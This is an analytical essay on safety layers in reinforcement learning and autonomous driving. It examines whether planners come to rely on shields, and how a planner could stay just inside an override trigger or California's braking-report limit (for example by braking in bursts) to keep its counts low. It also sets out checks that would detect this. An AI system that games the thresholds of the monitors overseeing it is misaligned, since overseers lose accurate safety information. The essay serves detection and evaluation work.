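The clearest evidence of leaning on a safety layer comes from a two-player version of Snake in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022). Each player steers a snake through corridors and wins by eating all of its own apples first or by cutting the other snake off.

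While the snake travels down a corridor, their safety layer, which they call a shield, computes the probability that each exit from the next crossing will lead to a collision within a set number of steps. It blocks the risky exits but always leaves at least one open. The team trained some agents (learned players) without the shield, some with it, and some with both the shield and a 100-point penalty for every blocked exit, the same penalty as for losing the game.

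They then played 1,000 games with each agent without the layer, and 1,000 with a strict version of it. These are the results for an agent with a reward that encouraged risky attacks:

| How the agent trained | Wins with the layer off | Wins with the layer on |
|---|---|---|
| No layer | 870 | 913 |
| Layer blocks exits with over 1 percent risk, no penalty | 698 | 906 |
| Same layer, with a penalty | 776 | 919 |
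| Layer blocks exits with over 50 percent risk, with a penalty | 741 | 925 |

With the safety layer on, the agents won between 906 and 925 games, a spread that chance could produce. With it off, the agent trained without a layer won 94 more games than the next best agent. Testing only with the layer on would have hidden this difference. Training rewards were also misleading, because every agent trained with a layer earned more than the one trained without.

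The penalty helped, but the penalised agents still did worse when run without the layer. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty came too early to be instructive. An agent trained without a layer loses points when it takes a bad exit and collides, whereas a penalised agent loses points for choosing an exit that might lead to a collision several moves later. They conclude that an agent trained with the layer probably needs it afterwards too.

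A second agent, whose reward favoured eating apples over attacking, showed much the same pattern, although the version trained beneath the strict layer with a penalty had far fewer collisions than the others trained beneath a layer. Each row of results seems to come from a single trained agent, so luck in training may account for part of the gaps.

### A docking spacecraft and a pendulum

To account for luck, Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents, ten for each of 88 combinations of task, learning algorithm, safety layer and training record. The ten agents in each combination differed only in their random seeds. After training, the researchers ran each agent through 100 trials with the layer on and 100 with it off. They called an agent dependent if its performance dropped significantly without the layer.

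In one task, the agent slowly docks a simulated spacecraft with another, and the safety layer enforces speed limits that tighten as they get closer. The table shows the results for the two-dimensional version with an on-policy algorithm. The percentages of steps come from dividing Hamilton and colleagues' averages per trial.

| How the agents trained | Steps the layer overrode | Docked, layer on | Steps over the speed limits, layer off | Docked, layer off |
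|---|---|---|---|---|
| No layer, no penalty | 60% | 60% | 51% | 47% |
| No layer, penalty for speeding | 0.14% | 67% | 0.15% | 68% |
| Layer, proposed command recorded | 69% | 85% | 67% | 83% |
| Layer, proposed command and penalty | 0.15% | 88% | 0.18% | 89% |
| Layer, executed command recorded | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The penalty affected speeding far more than the layer did. Agents trained with a penalty almost never broke the speed limits, whether or not they also trained with a layer, while agents trained without a penalty broke them on most steps. When run without the layer, agents trained with both the layer and a penalty docked 89 percent of the time, against 68 percent for those trained with only a penalty. This is evidence that training beneath a layer can produce a better controller, but with only ten agents in each group, two that failed to learn the task would account for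 most of the gap.

The override rate also indicated the share of steps on which the agents broke the limits when nothing stopped them. The two figures were close in every row, partly because the layer tests for almost the same thing as the rule. But the rate was a poor guide to docking. Agents overridden on 69 percent of steps docked more often than agents overridden on 0.14 percent.

The result depended on the type of layer. The layer in the table compares the spacecraft's state with a boundary that engineers worked out beforehand. Hamilton and colleagues also tested a layer that simulates its fallback controller from the next state and steps in if that controller could not stay safe. Agents trained beneath this second layer without a penalty docked in 92 percent of trials with it on and 34 percent with it off. For agents trained with a penalty, the figures were 73 and 46 percent. In the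 three-dimensional version of the task, however, the penalised agents docked in 89 percent of trials with the layer and 92 percent without it. The researchers found that agents sometimes become dependent on the layer. Agents in the same row could also differ because of their random seeds.

The size of the penalty may also matter. In the docking task, the penalty for an overridden step was 0.001 points, compared with a reward of 1 point for docking, and Hamilton and colleagues did not test other values.

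In a simpler task, the agent had to keep a pendulum upright for 200 steps. An on-policy algorithm that recorded the executed command produced agents that the safety layer overrode on 14 percent of steps. The pendulum never fell with the layer on, but stayed up for an average of 65 steps with it off. An off-policy algorithm that also recorded the executed command produced agents that the layer overrode three times in 1,000 trials, and the pendulum never fell with the layer off. This fits Krasowski and colleagues' expectation, although in the docking task the off-policy agents that learned from executed commands didn't improve at all.

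The pendulum results also include a case where a lower override count did not mean a safer agent. Off-policy agents trained without a safety layer or a penalty drew 294 interventions in 1,000 trials when the researchers added a layer after training. Agents trained with the layer, with only their proposed commands recorded, drew 37. With the layer off, the first group never fell in 1,000 trials, and the averages imply that the second group fell once, after about seven steps. One fall is weak evidence, but the second group drew about an eighth as many interventions and was clearly not eight times as safe. Most of the interventions on the first group were probably false alarms.

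Hamilton and colleagues recommend training without a safety layer and penalising unsafe behaviour directly. Where training itself has to be safe, they recommend using a layer with a penalty. Krasowski and colleagues also found that a penalty improved training in their benchmark, on a pendulum and a simulated drone. They report that every method they tested was safe, but by "provably safe" they mean that the layer guarantees safety during both training and operation, which does not cover the agent without the layer.

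### A guarantee for the planner alone

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, set out to train a controller that would be safe after the safety layer was removed. Their method, SAILR, starts with a fallback controller known to be safe from the starting position. For each proposed command, the layer estimates the risk of eventual failure if the planner's command runs now and the fallback drives from then on. It intervenes only if that risk exceeds the fallback's own by more than a threshold η. The difference between the two risks is the "advantage" in the title.

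In the cut-in, suppose the risk is 1 percent if the fallback brakes at once and 4 percent if the planner's throttle command is carried out first. With η at 2 percentage points, the layer overrides the planner because the 3-point difference exceeds η. If the road were so icy that both risks were 60 percent, the layer would not override the planner, since doing so wouldn't reduce the risk.

SAILR also ends the planner's training record when the safety layer steps in. The fallback takes over the actual driving, but the planner's record stops there with a reward of −1. The planner therefore loses any reward it could have earned in the rest of the drive, which can deter it much more strongly than a small penalty per activation.

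Wagener and colleagues prove that the risk of the trained planner driving alone is at most

fallback's estimated risk + (σ + η) / (1 − γ) + ε.

Here σ allows for errors in the layer's risk estimates. The discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, sets how much later rewards count. ε is how far the planner's total reward falls short of the best possible. With γ = 0.99, the middle term multiplies σ + η by 100. If the fallback's risk is 1 percent, σ is zero, η is 0.0001 and ε is 0.01, then the planner's risk is at most 3 percent.

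These values are very demanding. Each step earns at most 1 point, so with γ = 0.99 a whole drive earns at most 100. An ε of 0.01 therefore means training came within 0.01% of the maximum, which an engineer could hardly confirm for a real planner. A larger penalty relaxes this requirement. By Wagener and colleagues' analysis, raising the penalty from 1 to 100 would divide the contribution of ε by 100, but the guarantee about the planner's performance would be about half as tight, and the same ε might be harder to reach.

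Needless activations also lower the guaranteed performance, which falls in proportion to how often the best possible planner would trigger the layer. With the same γ and the original penalty, a 5 percent chance that it would allows a loss of up to 10 points out of 100. If the layer blocks something a good planner would do, such as a safe merge into a short gap, the planner in training learns not to do it.

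The proof also requires the layer to leave at least one acceptable command in every situation, and one experiment suggests why this matters. A simulated robot called the half-cheetah was rewarded for running fast but had to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. A simple layer predicted that height one step ahead and intervened if it was about to leave the range. The robot never broke the rule during training, but it was consistently unsafe without the layer. A robot trained under a layer that planned several steps ahead was consistently safe on its own. Wagener and colleagues think the simple layer probably let the robot get into positions where the layer would have rejected every command.

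A layer on a car could have the same flaw. In the cut-in, the layer with the headway trigger activates whatever the planner does, so the planner can't learn to brake promptly from a penalty for activations. The layer with the time-to-collision trigger doesn't activate if the planner brakes early enough, so a penalty for its activations rewards prompt braking.

The Snake layer met this condition, since it always left an exit open, yet its agents did worse alone even with a penalty. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the agents kept playing after a penalty and so didn't lose all their later rewards, and nobody showed that they played close to optimally. A guarantee that depends on nearly perfect learning may have little bearing on the learning that engineers achieve in practice.

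### If the layer always stays on

How a planner drives without its safety layer may matter little if the car will always have one. Some researchers treat the layer as a permanent part of the controller. *Learning When to Act* (2026) describes controllers that choose both a command and how long to wait before the next one. Disabling the layer and its penalty shortened the average wait on a pendulum from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds, when the goal was a longer wait, and made two other simulated systems noticeably less stable. The paper attributes this to the layer shaping what the controller can learn and then providing a minimum level of safety that the controller can exploit.

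That is a good argument for a pendulum with a safety layer that never fails, but a car's safety layer misses some dangers. Suppose a layer catches 95 percent of a planner's unsafe commands. If the planner makes 2 unsafe proposals per 1,000 miles, 0.1 get past the layer. If it has learned to rely on the layer and makes 20, 1 gets past, so the car carries out ten times as many unsafe commands even though the layer is just as good. The problem may be worse if the layer and the planner use the same perception software, because both can then miss the same objects.

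A high override rate is at least a warning that the planner may depend on the safety layer. In one variant of the pendulum experiment in *Learning When to Act*, the learned controller could no longer choose how long to wait, and the safety layer overrode it on 80.6 percent of steps. The pendulum stayed under control, but the combined system behaved like a standard hand-designed controller, and the learned part contributed very little.

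The count is harder to interpret if the layer also changes during training. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) build a layer that estimates risks from the agent's own experience. In their example, the layer estimates a command's risk at between 10 and 30 percent, and the limit is 20 percent. A cautious layer blocks the command. If more data narrowed the range to between 14 and 18 percent, the layer would allow the same command, and activations would fall even though the agent had learned nothing.

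Activations could also rise while an agent improves. The layer in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) starts by allowing actions nobody has tried, then blocks those resembling past mistakes, so it could become stricter as it collects mistakes. Waga and colleagues report that the layer often improved the resulting controller. To track progress by activations with either design, a team would have to save one version of the layer and test every version of the planner against it.

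### Testing a driving planner with the layer off

To find out whether a planner depends on its safety layer, a team has to switch the layer off and measure the planner alone. On public roads this removes a protection, though Phan-Minh and colleagues did it briefly in Las Vegas. In a simulator, a team can test the planner for far longer, and the results include the collisions that the layer would have prevented.

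Hamilton and colleagues' procedure carries over well. The team stops training, freezes the planner's software, and runs it through the same scenes with the layer on and then off. In the second set of runs, the layer can still compute its decisions without acting on them, so the team can log where it would have stepped in and what happened when it didn't. In the cut-in, this would show whether the planner brakes by itself or keeps driving until it hits the other car.

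Any planner with faults will have more collisions once the safety layer stops catching them, so an increase doesn't prove that the planner depends on the layer. The team therefore needs to compare it with a second planner, trained without the layer but with a penalty for dangerous driving. If the two have similar collision rates with the layer off, training beneath it did no harm. If the planner trained beneath the layer does clearly worse, as in Snake, it has probably learned to rely on the layer.

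A comparison of planners trained with and without the safety layer has to be fair. When Hamilton and colleagues tried to reproduce published results on safe learning, almost all of the claimed improvements disappeared once the conditions were equal. Some researchers had given the unprotected agents harder starting positions. Others had made them continue after a crash that no real machine could recover from, or had tuned the settings only for the method they were promoting. For a driving planner, both versions need the same scenes and tuning, and a run should end at the first collision. Training several copies of each version would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

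The planner will also reach situations it never saw in training. If the layer always acted at 1.5 seconds to collision, the planner has no experience of driving with 1 second left. Some of its failures will come from this unfamiliarity, but they still count, because the planner will face the same situations on the road whenever the layer misses something.

The Snake, docking, pendulum and half-cheetah results all come from small simulated tasks that don't involve driving in traffic. Vitelli and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues tested driving controllers with the safety layer off, but neither team had trained its controllers beneath that layer. Their results show how much of a planner's weakness a layer can hide, but not whether a planner learns to rely on it.

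Researchers have trained driving controllers beneath safety layers, and 18 of the 47 works in Krasowski and colleagues' survey concern driving. The works differ in what they record for training. Shao and colleagues (2021) trained a highway driver on its proposed commands, while Cheng and colleagues (2019) trained a cruise controller on the executed ones. Kochdumper and colleagues (2023) added a penalty in their work on drones and cars. Evidence from the small tasks suggests that these choices could lead to quite different planners with the layer off.

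Planners that learn from recordings of human drivers avoid the problem at first, because no safety layer is present when humans drive. The problem can return when a company retrains a planner on recordings of its own cars. If the logs contain only the executed commands, the planner will learn the layer's braking as good driving, including the needless braking for parked cars. To distinguish the planner's choices from the layer's, the company would have to store the proposed command beside the executed one and mark every step where they differ.

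## Can a planner lower the count by staying just inside the trigger?

A safety layer activates only when the car crosses a trigger condition, so a small change in driving can cause a large change in the count. Suppose a layer activates whenever headway falls below 1 second, which at 20 metres per second is a gap of 20 metres. A planner that follows at 19 metres sets off the layer behind every car, while one that follows at 21 metres never does, provided the layer measures the gap perfectly. The two drive almost equally safely, but their activation rates are very different.

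A planner's following distance can increase from 19 to 21 metres in several ways. The planner may learn the longer distance if training deducts points for each activation. An engineer may change the distance by hand. Or a team may test many versions, discard those with high counts, and end up with one that happens to follow at 21 metres.

### How much room to leave

Real layers measure distance imperfectly. If the layer's reading is often off by half a metre, a planner that keeps 20.1 metres will still set it off, so the planner benefits from leaving some extra room. A small model shows how much.

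Take one encounter, such as following a slower car. The planner keeps a margin that exceeds the limit by x metres. Each of those metres costs c points, because the car makes slower progress or lets others cut in. Each activation costs L points. The error in the layer's reading follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, so the layer activates with probability Φ(−x/s), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The expected cost is

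C(x) = cx + L Φ(−x/s).

An extra metre costs c and saves activations at a rate of L/s times the height of the bell curve at x/s. The total is lowest where these are equal:

c = L / (s√(2π)) × e^(−x²/2s²)

Solving for x gives

x = s √(2 ln(L / (c s √(2π)))).

With c = 1, L = 100 and s = 0.5 metres, the best x is about 1.5 metres, and the layer activates in about 0.15 percent of encounters. A penalty of 100 points is reasonable. In Wagener and colleagues' training method, an activation ends the planner's record, so with their γ of 0.99 the planner can lose up to 100 points of later reward.

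The formula doesn't include where the limit is or how dangerous the encounter is. If engineers set the limit at 15 metres, the planner keeps about 16.5 metres away, and if they set it at 10, it keeps about 11.5. Either way, the layer activates 15 times in 10,000 encounters, even if 11.5 metres is far too close on a wet road.

| Cost of an activation, L | Measurement error, s | Best distance beyond the limit | Activations per 10,000 encounters |
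|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 m | 1.5 m | 15 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 m | 1.8 m | 1.3 |
| 100 | 1 m | 2.7 m | 33 |
| 100 | 0.1 m | 0.35 m | 2.7 |

Raising the penalty for each activation tenfold cuts the count to a twelfth, but the car moves only 35 centimetres further from the limit. Reducing the sensor error from 0.5 to 0.1 metres lowers the activation rate by more than 80 percent, yet the planner drives more than a metre closer to the limit. A company could truthfully report both the sensor upgrade and the lower rate, and readers would naturally assume that its cars now kept more distance.

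If the penalty for an activation is less than c s √(2π), which is 1.25 points in the first row, the equation has no solution. The planner then does best to ignore the limit and let the layer intervene.

The model assumes that only progress and activations affect the planner's score, but most planners also lose points for collisions. A planner that keeps a distance of 20 metres to avoid collisions hardly ever sets off the layer if the limit is 15 metres, and moving the limit by a metre or two would change neither its driving nor its count. The formula describes planners constrained mainly by the limit.

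Staying just inside a limit may also be what the engineers wanted, just as a driver doing 64 in a 65 zone is obeying the law. If the limit marks the point where danger begins, and the layer measures well, a planner that keeps 1.5 metres clear of it has learned the right behaviour. Staying just inside becomes a problem when the limit only roughly matches the danger, as a fixed distance does.

Engineers can tie the limit directly to danger, as Wagener and colleagues do with their threshold η on added risk, but a planner can still stay just inside it and add up to η of risk at every step. Their bound for the whole drive multiplies η by 100 when γ is 0.99. An η of 2 percentage points looks fairly strict for a single decision, but it would allow 200 percentage points of added risk over the drive, so the bound would guarantee nothing.

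### California's braking limit

One of California's four new reports has published numerical thresholds. The California DMV requires a company testing on public roads to report any braking event in which its system slows the car at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and reduces its speed by at least 3 metres per second. The rule applies only where the posted speed limit is 35 miles per hour or higher.

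Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 miles per hour) on such a road when it detects a stationary obstacle 42 metres ahead. If the brakes act without delay, the stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the braking rate. The car stops in 33.3 metres if it brakes at 6 metres per second squared, and in 40.8 metres if it brakes at 4.9.

| Obstacle detected at | Braking at 6 m/s² | Braking at 4.9 m/s² |
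|---|---|---|
| 42 metres | stops 8.7 metres short; company files a braking report | stops 1.2 metres short; no braking report |
| 35 metres | stops 1.7 metres short; company files a braking report | hits the obstacle at about 7.5 m/s (17 mph); no braking report |

A planner that never braked harder than 4.9 m/s² would have a perfect record in this report, but it would hit any obstacle it detected between 33.3 and 40.8 metres away, which the planner braking at 6 m/s² would avoid. The collisions would appear in the company's crash reports, but such late detections may be rare.

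A more likely planner would brake at 4.9 metres per second squared when that was enough and harder when it wasn't. It would avoid the obstacle at 35 metres and trigger a report, but it would stop 1.2 metres short of the obstacle at 42 metres with no report. At 20 metres per second, a car covers 1.2 metres in 0.06 seconds, so a delay of that length in the brakes would use up the remaining distance.

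Braking more gently has a benefit, though. As in the earlier replay example, a driver who follows 20 metres behind at the same speed, reacts in 1.2 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared will hit a self-driving car that also brakes at 6. If the self-driving car brakes at 4.9, the follower stops 3.5 metres short. Other vehicles hit self-driving cars from behind far more often than self-driving cars hit obstacles. A planner that shifted to 4.9 might therefore reduce total collisions, but the braking count alone can't show whether it did.

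A planner could also stay inside the rule's limits on speed change and duration. Braking at 5.1 metres per second squared must last almost 0.6 seconds to cut the car's speed by 3 metres per second. Above 6, the car loses that much speed in under half a second, so the half-second minimum becomes the stricter condition. On a literal reading, a car could brake at 8 for 0.45 seconds, ease off to 4.9 for a tenth of a second, and repeat until it stopped, and the company would have nothing to report. Engineers are unlikely to build this on purpose, but a learning algorithm might settle on something like it if each report lowered its score. A company can also lower its count by testing on streets with a 30 mile per hour limit, where the rule doesn't apply and the cars meet more pedestrians.

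An earlier draft left fewer of these gaps. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) proposed to count braking above 0.5 g (4.9 metres per second squared) on any public road if the car also slowed by 7 miles per hour within one second. The draft set no minimum duration, so it would have caught the braking in bursts. The DMV said it changed the limit because harmless manoeuvres could show that a car was responding well, and over-reporting them could mislead the public. It restricted the rule to faster roads because unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision there.

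In these explanations, the California DMV now worries mainly about a car that brakes for no good reason and gets hit, whereas in the research behind the draft, hard braking was a symptom of reacting late. The DMV cited Feng and colleagues (2023) for that earlier view, along with an insurer's finding that drivers who brake hard more often are more likely to have an accident. For the threshold, it relied on a 2018 literature review by Kamla and colleagues, in which thresholds for passenger cars in cities clustered around 0.5 g. It also cited a 2021 analysis of American driving data by Mao and colleagues, which found that 0.47 g was best for picking out problematic drivers.

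All of this evidence comes from human drivers, few of whom could have aimed for 4.9 metres per second squared instead of 5.1. Hard braking may separate good human drivers from bad ones because nobody tunes their braking to the threshold, but a planner's engineers can do so exactly. Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law, meaning that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control behaviour. A car that brakes at 4.9 to avoid a report would still cross Mao and colleagues' threshold of about 4.6.

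The California DMV said in 2025 that it would use the braking reports to evaluate permit applications, so L in the model includes the loss from a delayed or refused permit. The department first planned to make applicants describe what had caused each braking event and how they had fixed it, but dropped the requirement because collecting the descriptions by hand would take too much work. The descriptions would have been the easiest way to learn whether a company had improved its detection or softened its braking.

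### Choosing versions by their counts

A planner can end up just inside California's limit for braking reports even if it has no information about the limit and nobody on the team knows where it is. Suppose a team has two versions, identical except that one brakes for obstacles at 6 metres per second squared and the other at 4.9. In a million miles on fast roads, each detects 60 obstacles at 42 metres and one at 35. Over a test of 100,000 miles, the version that brakes at 6 produces about six braking reports. The version that brakes at 4.9 produces none and has about a nine in ten chance of finishing the test without a collision. If the team releases the version with fewer reports, it will be choosing the one that hits an obstacle about once every million miles.

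Choosing the version with the fewest overrides also makes a planner look better by chance. Suppose a team tests ten equally good versions, each with 20 expected overrides over the test distance. The lowest of the ten counts will average about 13. If the team releases that version and publishes its count, readers will see a drop of about a third even though the planner has not improved.

Retesting on fresh miles removes the effect of chance, because the released version's count should return to about 20. The version that brakes at 4.9 would still have a count of zero, since it stays under the limit every time. A count that stays low in a second test could therefore reflect either better driving or driving just inside the limit.

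Zhou and colleagues' simulated cruise control experiments show why the fresh test matters. In their main comparison, a filter that kept updating its error margin beat one with a default fixed margin. They then chose a fixed margin on one set of runs and tested it on another. The chosen margin kept 162 of 180 runs safe and the updated one kept 158, a difference that chance could easily explain. Much of the advantage of updating had come from comparing it with an untuned fixed margin.

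A company's training records can help show whether a planner learned to stay inside the trigger or was selected for doing so. If the training reward penalized activations, or the safety layer was active in training, the planner may have learned the limit. Otherwise, a suspiciously low count suggests selection or a manual change. To check for selection, outsiders would need to know how many versions the company tested and the count for each, but companies have little reason to publish counts for rejected versions.

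### What experiments have found so far

The arithmetic of the braking example follows from its assumptions, but it is unknown whether any company's planner has shifted its driving towards California's limit. The reports became mandatory only in August 2026, and companies had known the final limits since at least April. The state therefore has no record of how the cars braked before companies knew the limit.

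Small simulations offer some support for the general idea. In Hamilton and colleagues' pendulum task, training agents with a safety layer reduced the number of later interventions without making the agents safer, but nobody measured whether they were staying close to the limit.

There is less evidence from driving, because neither Vitelli and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues trained their controllers with the safety layers they tested active. The closest case on real roads is Uber's limit on hard braking in Arizona, but engineers chose that limit and no planner learned it. It is therefore still only a prediction that a driving planner will settle a metre or two beyond a limit. This would be easy to test, because researchers have already trained driving controllers with safety layers active in simulation and could plot how close those controllers drive to the limit.

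### Margins that bunch at the limit

The simplest check is whether the margins, including all those that caused no activation, cluster just on the safe side of the trigger. Tax researchers do the same with incomes that cluster below a threshold where the tax bill jumps.

Suppose a company's cars make fewer and fewer stops at each higher level of braking, and then the company starts to brake at 4.9 wherever that is enough. These are invented monthly figures for stops on fast roads that last long enough to count:

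| Hardest braking, m/s² | Stops before the change | Stops after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 to 5 | 200 | 290 |
| 5 to 5.5 | 100 | 20 |
| 5.5 to 6 | 50 | 40 |
| 6 to 6.5 | 25 | 25 |

The company's braking reports fall from 175 to 85 a month, although the cars still meet the same obstacles at the same distances. An engineer with the full log would spot the cluster of stops between 4.5 and 5. Outsiders see only the events above 5, but they can still see that there are now fewer stops just above the limit than in the next band up. California DMV's *Braking Event Reporting Template* (2025) has a column for the highest braking rate, which this check needs.

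Some thinning just above 5 would occur even if no planner were tuned to stay under the trigger, because gentler braking takes longer to remove 3 metres per second, so short stops at 5.1 are not counted. Comparing a company's later months with its earlier ones, or with other companies' reports, would be safer than judging from the shape of the distribution alone.

The template also has columns for the distance to the object and the closing speed when braking began. For a stationary object, an outsider can use them to calculate the least braking that would have avoided it, which is the closing speed squared divided by twice the distance. That is 4.8 metres per second squared for the obstacle at 42 metres and 5.7 for the one at 35 metres. If a company's cars start to detect obstacles earlier, reports should become rarer both where less than 5 would have been enough and where more was needed.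 If the company has only reduced its braking to stay under the limit, the first kind should disappear while the second remains. This check uses only data that California already collects, but it doesn't work for objects that are moving or that the car failed to recognise.

Bunching near the limit in a safety layer's logs can come from the layer rather than the planner. Zhou and colleagues' filters make the smallest change that satisfies the constraint, so a corrected command often leaves the car right at the limit. In one of their comparisons, adding only a calibrated margin for prediction error, equal to about 9 centimetres of following distance, raised the share of safe runs from 83.0 to 87.6 percent. Many of the unsafe runs had probably missed the required gap by very little. An engineer looking for bunching caused by the planner should therefore examine what the planner proposes, or run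 it with the layer switched off.

### A limit the planner has never met

A team can also keep a second limit that it doesn't use to train or tune the planner or to choose releases. If the planner has become safer, it should cross both limits less often. If it has only learned where the first limit is, it should cross the second about as often as before.

Suppose the layer's limit is 15 metres, the hidden limit is 18 metres, and the layer's measurement error is half a metre. One planner has settled at 16.5 metres, as in the model, and another keeps 20 metres out of caution. In 10,000 encounters, the first sets off the layer 15 times and the second never does, so both look excellent. But the first appears to cross the hidden limit in almost every encounter, and the second appears to cross it less than once in all 10,000.

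A planner is less likely to satisfy a hidden limit by accident if the limit is in a different unit from the trigger. For braking, a team could record the distance left when the car has stopped and flag anything under 2 metres. The stop at 4.9 metres per second squared, which leaves 1.2 metres, would fail, while the stop at 6 from the same distance would pass easily. The hidden limit has to measure something that matters in itself, because a planner may have good reasons to cross an arbitrary one.

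Once a team rejects a version for crossing the hidden limit too often, that limit starts to shape the planner too, and after enough releases it will be no better hidden than the original. Teams would therefore have to replace it from time to time. A regulator could in principle keep its own hidden limit and apply it to logs that companies had to hand over, but California publishes its limit in the regulation, and fair notice to companies probably requires that.

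### Moving the limit without retraining

In the remaining check, the team freezes the planner, tightens the safety layer's limit slightly and replays the same scenes. The layer should then trigger far more often if the planner has been driving just inside the limit, but about as often as before if the planner keeps its distance for other reasons.

In the model, the planner sits 1.5 metres beyond the limit and sets off the layer in 0.15 percent of encounters. If the team moves the limit 1 metre closer to where the planner drives, the layer activates in 17 percent of encounters, about 110 times as often. A second planner, whose gaps vary widely with the traffic, averages 15 metres beyond the limit with a standard deviation of 5. It sets off the layer in 0.14 percent of encounters at the original limit, so the original counts could not distinguish the two planners. Moving the limit by a metre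 raises the second planner's rate only to 0.27 percent.

Tightening the limit makes the layer more cautious, so a team could test this on public roads with a safety driver aboard, though it would cause some needless braking. Loosening the limit should be tested in a simulator. If the team retrains the planner with the new limit and its usual margin moves by the same metre, that is strong evidence that the planner learned the limit rather than the danger.

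Two of Zhou and colleagues' filters come close to this experiment. They appear to differ only in their fixed margins, equal to about 9 and 45 centimetres of following distance, and the same frozen controllers drove under both. Widening the margin raised the share of altered steps only from 6.51 to 6.77 percent. Under the model, a planner that had settled beside the limit would have shown roughly an eightfold increase. The small change is expected from controllers that never trained with a filter, although the 36-centimetre shift is also small compared with the 33-metre gap required at 20 metres per second.

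The share of safe runs rose more, from 88.9 to 95.3 percent, but no run under either filter ended in a collision, so all of the improvement came from having fewer runs in which the car came closer than the required gap.

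## How can two planners be compared fairly with override data?

A company that wants to show progress usually quotes one number calculated from its override counts, and rarely publishes its margins or its results with the safety layer off. Nvidia, Tesla, the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye and the self-driving truck company Aurora have each used a different number.

### A percentage of driving time

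In 2016, Nvidia engineers had trained a neural network to steer a car from camera images and needed a score for it. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, tested it in a simulator on recordings of about 100 miles of New Jersey roads. Whenever the simulated car strayed more than a metre from the centre of its lane, the simulator logged an intervention and put the car back. The team assumed that a real intervention would take six seconds, enough for a person to take control, re-centre the car and restart the system. The score is

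autonomy = (1 − 6 × interventions / elapsed seconds) × 100.

Ten interventions in 600 seconds give a score of 90 percent, which sounds better than one intervention a minute. The score also hardly changes near the top of the scale. At 30 miles per hour, Waymo's 2025 disengagement rate would give 99.9997 percent, and a rate ten times as high would give 99.997 percent.

The simulated trigger also didn't account for other road users, so a car centred in its lane and heading for a stopped truck would not have triggered an intervention. On real roads, the team measured the share of time the car steered itself, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. The result was about 98 percent on a typical drive, which is about one intervention every five minutes if each took six seconds.

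The formula is now rarely used, although *AutoDRIVE* (2022), an academic project, still used it to report 100 percent autonomy for a simulated car lapping a track. By then, the formula's six seconds was justified differently, as the time an average unaware person needs to intervene.

### Miles per critical intervention

Tesla's Full Self-Driving needs a driver's supervision, so the company talks about the distance between necessary interventions, but it has published only ratios. Electrek (2025) reports that Tesla promised five to six times as many miles between necessary interventions with version 13 as with version 12.5. Tesla had claimed a roughly threefold gain for an earlier release, which Electrek questioned because the company had never released a starting figure.

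The missing figures come from Tesla owners who volunteer to log their drives in a shared dataset. According to Fortune (2025), Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, welcomed data from it that showed 724 highway miles per critical intervention on version 13.2, up from 85 on version 12.5. A few weeks later, with almost twice as many miles in the dataset, the highway figure had dropped to 624. The overall figure was 489 miles, or 2.7 times the version 12.5 average of 183.

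Chance could easily produce such movements. At 489 miles per critical intervention, about 16,000 miles of driving includes only 33 critical interventions, which gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 350 to 700 miles per intervention.

The volunteers also decide for themselves which disengagements are critical, and nobody audits their labels. Electrek gives 28 miles per disengagement of any kind and 181 per critical one for version 12.3.6. For version 12.5.2, the figures were 17 and 35, from 2,500 miles. The later version had 1.6 times as many disengagements per mile and five times as many critical ones. Different owners driving on different roads may explain some of the difference.

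Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the software's development, has said that critical interventions must be as rare as human collisions before Tesla can drop the supervision. That is a stricter standard than matching human drivers' crash rate, because many critical interventions would not have ended in a crash. To match the crash rate that Bloomfield and colleagues used, one every 213,000 miles, the volunteers' 489 miles between critical interventions would have to increase more than 400-fold.

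Tesla evidently tracks miles between disengagements, since its monthly reports mention them, but Electrek writes that the company has never shared the data. Tesla's *Article 39*, the evidence page for its application for European approval, lists eight studies, none of them about miles per intervention. In the closest study, Tesla repeated drives on fixed routes in six European cities. Each junction, crosswalk or traffic light on a route is a test, and the car fails if the safety driver has to disengage there. Tesla ignores disengagements outside these predefined scenarios.

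Tesla reports an overall pass rate above 99 percent and no safety-critical events. Its tables add up to 2,267 failures in about 233,000 tests over roughly 14,200 miles, or one failed test every six miles. The distance between takeovers must be longer, because one takeover can count as a failure for a junction, its traffic light and its crosswalk. Tesla also chose these routes because they were hard. Both figures come from the same drives, but a reader who saw only the pass rate would form a very different opinion of the car from one who saw only the miles per failed test.

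### Hours between failures

In its *MBLY Q3 2024 Earnings Call*, Mobileye named mean time between critical interventions, the hours driven divided by the number of critical interventions, as its measure of performance. This measure depends on speed. A planner that drives the same streets at 20 miles per hour instead of 25, with the same number of critical interventions per mile, scores 25 percent better. Time spent waiting behind a parked truck also adds to the score until someone takes over.

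For cars that drive without supervision, Mobileye uses mean time between failures, the average time a system operates without a failure. Mobileye calculates it separately for perception and for driving policy, its term for the planner. This separation is the most useful idea in any of these measures for judging a planner, because improving the camera should not change the planner's figure. Mobileye also argues that a high figure is critical but not enough, because people expect drivers to avoid recklessness as well as crashes.

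Mobileye doesn't appear to publish a figure for its own system. On a call about its first-quarter results, it described a drive on an unfamiliar route through heavy snow with "very few interventions encountered". It did give a figure for Tesla in a January 2025 talk, which Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”* reports as a mean time between failures of 5 to 10 hours. At 30 miles per hour that is 150 to 300 miles, a range that includes the volunteers' 183 miles for version 12.5.

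### Miles and loads without help

Aurora's autonomy performance indicator has the fullest public definition of the four. In a footnote to Aurora's *Fourth Quarter 2024 Shareholder Letter* (2025), the company defines it as the percentage of commercially representative miles on its Dallas to Houston route that fall into one of three groups:

- miles without help from a person in the truck or at the roadside
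- miles driven autonomously with remote input
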